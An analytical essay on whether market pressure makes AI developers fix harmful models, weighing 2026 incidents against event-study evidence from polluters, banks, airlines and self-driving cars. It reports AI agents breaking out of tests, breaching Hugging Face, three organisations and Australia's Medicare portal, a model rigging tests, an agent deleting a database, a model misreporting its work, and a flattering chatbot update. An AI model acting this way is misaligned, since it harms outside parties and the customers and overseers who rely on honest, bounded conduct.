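Lost business doesn't explain this well, since reported revenue kept rising over the following weeks. Fear of losing customers might, because a company that reads about agents breaking out of a test could reasonably wonder what they would do inside its own network. OpenAI also had its own systems to protect, and it faced pressure from officials, including an inquiry into the breach that US Senator Josh Hawley opened in September, as Axios reported. Since these motives could each have led to the same response, the case can't show which of them would have been enough.

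### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly and that harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. It also reported that the tests went back to April, around three months before the announcement.

Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's. Anthropic may have looked harder at its own tests because of what had happened to a competitor, expected the news to come out anyway, or believed it owed the public an account. An announcement made under these conditions is weaker evidence of conviction than an unprompted one. In August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. These pauses slowed its work somewhat, but no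 one has documented any lost customers.

### Australia's Medicare portal

The best-documented case of harm to an outsider is the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
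|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

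The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed the incident for almost three months, and OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. No customer could have applied pressure during that time, and neither could the victim, because it didn't know it had been harmed.

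The delay after 12 August is harder to excuse. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency, and then wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten hours, down from about two and a half years. If he is right, a month is a long time to leave the owner of a vulnerable system uninformed. The government caused some of the later delay, since the email went unread for nearly 36 hours and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

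OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian members of parliament in October and described new safeguards. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, the company wanted to restore the confidence of officials and consumers. That motive is partly commercial, but it depended on the breach becoming public.

OpenAI also faced almost no legal pressure. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, that police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. In the repair rule, both the share of customers who noticed (n) and the share of harm that the law made the developer bear (k) were close to zero, so a developer guided only by that rule would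 have done nothing. OpenAI still searched its records, reported the breach and changed its safeguards, so the rule leaves out a motive that matters, whether reputation, conviction or the expectation of future laws.

New laws are now fairly likely, as the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The recommendations include a regulator with power to penalise developers and test their models, a deadline for reporting breaches, and possibly a crime of failing to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

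Until then, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, in the Czech magazine Computertrends, notes that developers decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. That can make concealment more profitable than disclosure. Suppose reporting a breach would cost a developer $50 million in embarrassment and lost contracts, while concealing it would carry a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost $200 million in lost business. Silence would then cost $20 million on average, so a developer that cared only about money would stay silent. A $500 million fine for concealing a breach would raise that average by $50 million, to $70 million, and the developer would report it.

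The Australian plan also gives companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which makes reporting less risky for them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They may well be sincere, because a developer that discloses alone looks worse than rivals that stay silent, and a law that binds everyone removes most of that disadvantage. Customers would also benefit, because they could compare suppliers by their records.

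### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users.

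OpenAI's staff noticed these faults before the model reached the public, and the company gave up sales to deal with them. It cancelled the model, which was due in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, a delay of between two and a half and seven weeks.

That delay probably cost less than it sounds, because customers could still buy the existing Astra. Suppose the update would have raised OpenAI's sales by 3% (an invented figure). At the reported run rate of about $70 billion, the company would have lost roughly $40 million in sales a week, or between $100 million and $270 million in all. Holding the model back made financial sense on these numbers, because the company would have lost $700 million if releasing a model that exceeded its authority had driven away customers worth 1% of annual sales.

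Buyers also care about these faults. A model that goes beyond its instructions may delete a customer's files, and one that misreports its work wastes the customer's time, as Greenblatt found with Claude. So the decision is consistent with the strong version of the claim about customers, but it is equally consistent with conviction and with fear of what regulators would do after a summer of break-ins. It also fits OpenAI's promise, made after the flattering update, to block launches over dishonesty even if users liked the model.

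The decision would be better evidence of conviction if customers could not have seen the faults. OpenAI came closer to that case when it paused training of its most capable systems after another agent got around its internet restrictions in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training only recently, after cutting off the systems' internet access. No customer used those systems, and the immediate risk was to outsiders.

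There are hints that OpenAI lost some investor confidence that year. In September, the press reported that it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By November, Bloomberg put the figure at $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until the next year. Investors may have been reacting to the incidents, to the delays they caused, or to something unrelated. The $1.4 trillion is also a poor baseline because it was only what OpenAI hoped for, and $1.25 trillion was still far above the $852 billion at which investors had valued the company in March.

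### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it wanted to avoid slowing development. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

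A developer that is six months ahead can pause for four months and still be first. One that is only a month ahead falls three months behind by doing the same, and customers who want the best model will leave. A pledge to pause only with a large lead therefore applies mostly when the developer would lose little by pausing. Since the leading developers have models of similar quality, none of them is likely to have such a lead for long.

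Competition complicates the claim that customer demand gives developers a reason to fix misalignment. Customers can leave a faulty supplier for a rival, but a developer that stops to deal with a danger customers don't see can also lose business to that rival.

A week before the new policy took effect, Dario Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this even harder (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). The company's revenue had grown tenfold in each of the past three years, and it was trying to keep up that rate. It had just raised $30 billion, and an industry analyst told Quiroz-Gutierrez that investors in AI companies were desperate for a return. Amodei had earlier said that if Anthropic stayed on the sidelines, it would lose and cease to exist.

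Commercial pressure is thus a good explanation for the change, but Anthropic's safety argument might also be correct. If a rival with weaker safeguards would take its place, a pause by one company protects nobody. But a company that only wanted to keep its customers would make the same argument. Anthropic's behaviour since then doesn't make its motives clear. It paused some of its riskier training that summer although no pledge required it to, but this was after its models had breached real organisations. Pausing part of its training for several weeks also costs far less than stopping development.

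### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the dropped pledge because it was a change of policy rather than a response to a fault. "None" in the last column means nobody has documented a loss, though there may have been one.

| Case | Who bore the harm | Who noticed first | Time to respond | What best explains the response | Documented commercial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet rigs tests | Programmers who bought it | Anthropic, before launch | Partial repair before launch; large improvement after three months | Customers and Anthropic's own standards | None |
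| Replit's agent deletes a database | One customer | The customer | About two days | A customer complaining in public | A promised refund |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Users and people close to them | A few expert testers, vaguely; then users | About four days | Complaints and press coverage | None |
| Removal of GPT-4o | Users who preferred it | Users | Days | Paying customers | None |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Weeks for the first pause; months for new safeguards | Reputation, officials and OpenAI's own security | Slower training and releases |
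| Breaches by Anthropic's models | Three organisations | Unclear | Up to three months or so before disclosure | Reputation or conviction | Slower training |
| Medicare portal | Australian government | OpenAI, after almost two months | 83 days before it told the agency | Reputation and expected laws | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI's testers | Replacement within two months | Customers would be enough, but other motives fit | Delayed sales, amount unknown |

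Developers responded within days when customers could see the fault, but took weeks or months when outsiders were harmed. The critics would expect this gap, but some of it exists because some problems are harder to fix. Restoring last week's version of a chatbot is much easier than containing hundreds of agents that can break into other companies. The Claude case also took months, although its victims were customers.

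Eight hand-picked cases can't show how often such harm happens. They became known because they were dramatic or because a developer chose to announce them, so faults that nobody has found are missing. They involve only three companies over about a year and a half. Much of the evidence also comes from the developers, who can tell outsiders what they did but have an incentive to describe their motives favourably. The incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's three organisations all happened in the same summer, so the responses to them aren't independent. Pressure over one breach probably affected how developers handled the next.

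A complete register of incidents would be much better evidence, because researchers could compare faults that harmed customers with similar faults that harmed outsiders. Australia's planned reporting rules might eventually lead to a register, but it would contain only the incidents that developers detect.

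## Evidence from cars, airlines and other industries

Eight incidents at three AI companies are too few to show how customers usually react when a firm harms somebody else. Older industries have a much longer record, and many of their firms are publicly traded, so economists can use share prices to estimate what a scandal cost a firm within days of the news. They have done this for polluters, banks and airlines, in some cases separating harm to customers from harm to outsiders.

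### How an event study works

An *event study* estimates what news cost a company from the unusual movement of its share price. The economist first uses several months of daily prices to work out how the share normally moves with the market. The part of a day's return that this relationship doesn't explain is the *abnormal return*:

AR = R − (α + β·R_m).

Here R is the share's return that day, R_m is the market's return, α is the share's usual daily drift, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market.

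Suppose a regulator announces that a company worth $10 billion has cheated its customers. The company's share price normally moves exactly with the market (α = 0 and β = 1). That day the market falls 1% and the share price falls 4%, so the abnormal return is −3% and the news has cost shareholders $300 million. Fines and compensation come to $50 million. The remaining $250 million is the *reputational loss*, which is what investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will be less willing to deal with it.

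That number is only the investors' guess, and investors can be badly wrong. In 2008 people mistook a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company for a new one, and the company's shares fell 76%. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers*, report that the shares were still down more than 11% after the error came to light.

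Single events are also noisy. If a share price typically moves 2% a day for other reasons, a 3% fall after one event is weak evidence that the event caused it. Averaging over 40 unrelated events reduces the noise to about 0.3%, so an average fall of 3% stands out clearly.

This method is hard to apply to AI companies. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Some other developers belong to technology companies so large that the effect would be too small to detect. For example, a $1 billion loss is 0.03% of the value of a $3 trillion company.

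### Polluters and banks

Pollution mostly harms people who aren't the polluter's customers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared companies' stock market losses from violating environmental law with what the law made them pay. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them.

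The companies' shares did fall, but the loss in value was about equal to the legal penalties. If the $10 billion company had polluted a river and paid $300 million in penalties, its value would have dropped by roughly $300 million, leaving no reputational loss. Companies with larger penalties lost more on the stock market. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the law is the main discipline on polluters. An earlier working paper, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), reported that shares fell by an average of 1.58% on news of an allegation and 1.92% on news of charges or a lawsuit.

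*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the original findings and then repeated the analysis on newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and there was still no significant reputational loss on average.

Companies that deceive their own investors do much worse than companies that pollute. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that the reputational loss from false accounts was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. But fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who is harmed, so comparing cases within one system of regulation is more informative.

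Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, made such a comparison in Britain. Between 2001 and early 2011, British financial regulators normally announced a case only once, after they had finished investigating and set the penalty. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day. The researchers started with 341 announcements and kept 40, dropping those about individuals or unlisted companies, those that had leaked, and those where other news could have moved the share price.

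| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Share price over three days, relative to the market | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Average fine, as a share of the company's value | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Average compensation, as a share of the company's value | 0.18% | 0 |
| Reputational effect | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The small gains in the last column are not statistically significant. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation combined.

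Armour and colleagues think customers punish a firm for misconduct that suggests it may mistreat them. In December 2002 the regulator fined Abbey Life, a subsidiary of Lloyds, £1 million for mis-selling policies that were supposed to pay off mortgages, and compensation came to £140 million. This gave potential customers a new reason to hesitate before buying a policy from the group. That same month the regulator fined the Royal Bank of Scotland £750,000 for breaking the rules against money laundering, but honest depositors learned nothing from this about how the bank would treat them.

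The companies' reputational losses could also reflect the profits they gave up by stopping the misconduct, but this probably isn't the main reason. Among the cases that harmed customers or investors, these losses were no larger where the misconduct had clearly been profitable.

The evidence about outsiders is thinner than it looks in the table. With only 14 cases, the true average could be anything from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 2.5%. Half of the 14 were failures to report trades properly, and it is hard to say who lost money from those. The other group mixes customers with investors. Six of its 26 cases were late announcements to the stock market, and when investors mark down a company for misleading them, that isn't evidence about customer demand. Still, the difference between the two groups is statistically significant, and the pollution studies found similar results with far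 more cases.

In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded that penalties should be much greater when the victims are outsiders. The fine has to provide all of the deterrence if customers won't punish the firm.

This may apply less to AI than to banks. The staff who check for money laundering are mostly not the people who sell mortgages, so customers can infer little about the second group from a failure by the first. An AI developer often sells much the same model to everyone. If that model attacks a stranger, customers who make the connection learn something about the system running in their own businesses. They learn much less if the harm came from an internal model that the developer doesn't sell.

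### What passengers did after crashes

Airline crashes should be an easy case for the claim that customers make companies fix dangerous products, because most of the victims are customers, crashes are widely reported, and the public knows which airline was involved. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tested whether passengers avoided an airline after it had a crash. The answer matters because airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash but can't insure against losing passengers.

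Most airline passengers kept flying after crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman found little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one in later crashes. In their review of earlier work, Akyildirim and colleagues put the estimated loss at 10 to 15% of one month's traffic, or about 1% of a year's. The airlines' shares fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was quite small compared with the total cost of the accident to society. According to the same review, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) also found evidence of a modest financial penalty.

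The passengers may have been sensible. In 2018 there was about one fatal crash for every 3 million flights. Suppose an airline with 500,000 flights a year is either average or twice as dangerous as average, and a passenger thinks both are equally likely. An average airline has about a 15% chance of at least one fatal crash in a year, and the dangerous one has about a 28% chance. If the airline has a fatal crash that year, she should be about 65% sure that it is the dangerous one. Her estimate of the risk on her next flight rises from 1 in 2 million to about 1 in 1.8 million. Few people would pay much more or take a connecting flight to avoid that increase.

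So customers may learn very little about the seller from even a visible, deadly failure when such failures are rare. Their reaction is then too weak to give the airline much reason to prevent the next one.

Passengers may also assume that regulators keep every airline above a decent minimum. If so, their calm depends partly on regulation, and we can learn little from it about an unregulated market. The economist Ian Savage observes that safety is arguably the most important quality of air travel, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly.

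Aircraft makers also have some incentive to make their products safe. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that a manufacturer lost $21.3 million in value on average after a fatal crash that called the structure of its aircraft into question. He thought regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss, and that market forces caused part of it. The loss is not large, though. For a crash that killed 100 people, it would come to $213,000 per death.

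At least at first, a company's losses after a disaster seem to depend less on whether it was to blame than one would hope. Akyildirim and colleagues found that the makers of an aircraft's engines lost 1.64% of their value on average on the first day after a disaster, and that they suffered financially whether or not the engines had anything to do with it. Over six months their shares did more than 6.5% worse than the market, although other events may have contributed. A penalty that falls on careful and careless firms alike gives neither much reason to be careful. Klein and Leffler describe a similar problem when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product.

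Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, are even more sceptical. They accept that airline shares move a lot after accidents, but attribute this to investors who treat the shares as short-term bets. In their view, the falls in share price give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

Customers do sometimes abandon an airline. Malaysia Airlines lost two aircraft within months in 2014, and the government ended up nationalising it. A missile brought down the second plane, so even here the penalty didn't closely follow the airline's own conduct, although two disasters so close together look like much stronger evidence against an airline than one.

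### Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the market rewarding safety comes from self-driving cars. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare four companies as they stood in early 2025:

| Company | Attitude to safety | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious expansion and voluntary openness | Ahead of Cruise, with the best safety results |
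| Cruise | More aggressive, with worse results | Due to shut down that year |
| Tesla | Aggressive; critics accuse it of using customers as testers | Facing lawsuits and regulators, with the cost still unclear |
| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had been forced to sell its self-driving unit |

They say that market success has gone strongly with safety, and they believe the safety caused the success.

Four companies are too few to establish that safety led to success. If the two were unrelated, the safest company would still have a one in four chance of being the most successful. Something else could also explain both. A company with better engineers would have fewer crashes and a better service, and one with a patient, wealthy owner could afford to expand slowly. Tesla's result was also not yet known.

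The bigger problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the four companies has no example of customers leaving one because it was unsafe. Regulators took away Cruise's permit after one of its cars injured a pedestrian, who was not a customer. Nobody could then book a ride, so the case doesn't show whether passengers would have left by choice. Narayanan and Kapoor say that losing the permit was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. They also call safety a factor in Uber's failure, but don't say whether customers, regulators or Uber's own managers acted on it. The pressure they mention on Tesla comes from courts and regulators.

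They describe the role of regulation here as "small but helpful". It was small because regulators wrote few detailed rules and mostly set standards, gathered evidence and watched. But every company knew it could lose its licence, as Cruise did, and that threat can change how a company behaves even when nobody carries it out.

Safety did pay for Waymo, in that a careful company kept its permit and then had one competitor fewer. This supports the weak version of the claim about customers, in which demand and law work together. It doesn't support Verdon's version, in which the market does better without heavy regulation, unless one counts a regulator who can shut the business down as light regulation. (He might, since the rules themselves were few.)

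An AI developer faces nothing quite like this when it sells a refund agent, because a shop can start using the agent without a permit, so there is usually none to lose.

### Social media

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets don't always reward safety. Their counterexample is the software that decides what people see on social media, which is a kind of AI. They think the companies have arguably paid too little attention to its harms, that market forces failed to align revenue with the public good, and that regulators were slow. Competition made things worse, because TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations too.

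They give two reasons why transport went differently. The first is that harm is much easier to trace to a car than to social media, so a crash damages the company's reputation at once. The second is that societies have had more than a century to develop expectations about safe transport. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

Customers will be able to trace some harms to AI products more easily than others. Double refunds are like a car crash, since a shop's manager can trace them to the AI agent from a bank statement. Flattering advice is more like social media, because the harm builds up over months and has many other possible causes, and the user enjoys the product in the meantime. Better records could make some harms easier to trace. For example, a log of everything an agent did would let the manager find the cause of a missing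 payment. Conversation logs won't settle whether a chatbot's advice damaged a user's marriage, because they don't show how the marriage would have gone without it.

### Steamboats, mines and meat

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that races to the bottom on safety were extremely common in the past. Their American examples are steamboats in the 19th century, mining and meatpacking in the 19th and early 20th centuries, and clothing factories and aviation in the early 20th century. They say each race ended when regulation made companies bear costs they had been pushing onto others.

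Some of the people harmed in these industries weren't customers. Miners and garment workers, for example, were employees, although they could in principle have demanded higher pay for dangerous work. But the steamboat passengers and the people who ate the meat were customers. Boiler explosions were highly visible, yet passengers couldn't make the owners run safe boats, presumably because nobody buying a ticket could inspect the boiler. Customer demand can therefore fail to protect customers as well as outsiders if customers can't judge the product beforehand.

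Aviation is on the list of races, but people now hold it up as a model of safety. Its safety record follows about a century of rules and inspections, so it can't be credited to passenger demand alone.

Regulators can set standards and inspect companies, or make companies liable for the harm they cause. They can also work through customers, using labels and certificates to give buyers information they couldn't find for themselves, so that buyers can choose the safer product. Someone who trusts markets could consistently support labels and certificates for AI. Verdon's independent auditors would inform buyers in a similar way, if buyers had reason to believe them.

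### Disasters without a record

Airlines flew about 46 million flights in 2018. At one fatal accident per 3 million flights, that means about 15 fatal accidents a year. If the rate doubled, there would be about 30, and people would notice within a year or so. Investigators can examine each crash, and manufacturers can change the part that failed and see over the next few years whether the change worked.

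A catastrophe that has never happened provides none of this. Suppose one AI developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing something like the payment attack, and another has a 1 in 100 chance. After 20 years, the first has a 98% chance of a clean record and the second an 82% chance. Customers, investors and insurers would most likely see two identical histories, though one developer is ten times as dangerous. It would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a developer's yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000.

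The size of an accident also matters. Nearly all plane crashes kill at most a few hundred people, and the airline, its insurers and the courts are still there afterwards to deal with the consequences. A much larger catastrophe would raise the judgment-proof problem, since shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, however much harm it causes.

A large accident might still matter commercially by hurting a whole industry, as the history of nuclear power suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor, discussing competition between countries, note that nuclear power caused a powerful backlash in many places, and that people generally think this badly limited the industry. After a disaster at one AI developer, all of them could likewise lose customers. This risk gives each developer a reason to want its rivals regulated, but a weaker reason to spend money on its own safety, because the rivals would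 bear part of the loss if its model caused the disaster.

Smaller failures could partly make up for the missing record. Airlines learn from near misses as well as crashes, and an agent's escape from a test environment may be a near miss for something worse. The developer can look for the cause and fix it while the damage is still limited. That works if small and large failures have the same cause and the developer reports the small ones. But a system that behaves well until the stakes are high would produce no near misses to learn from.
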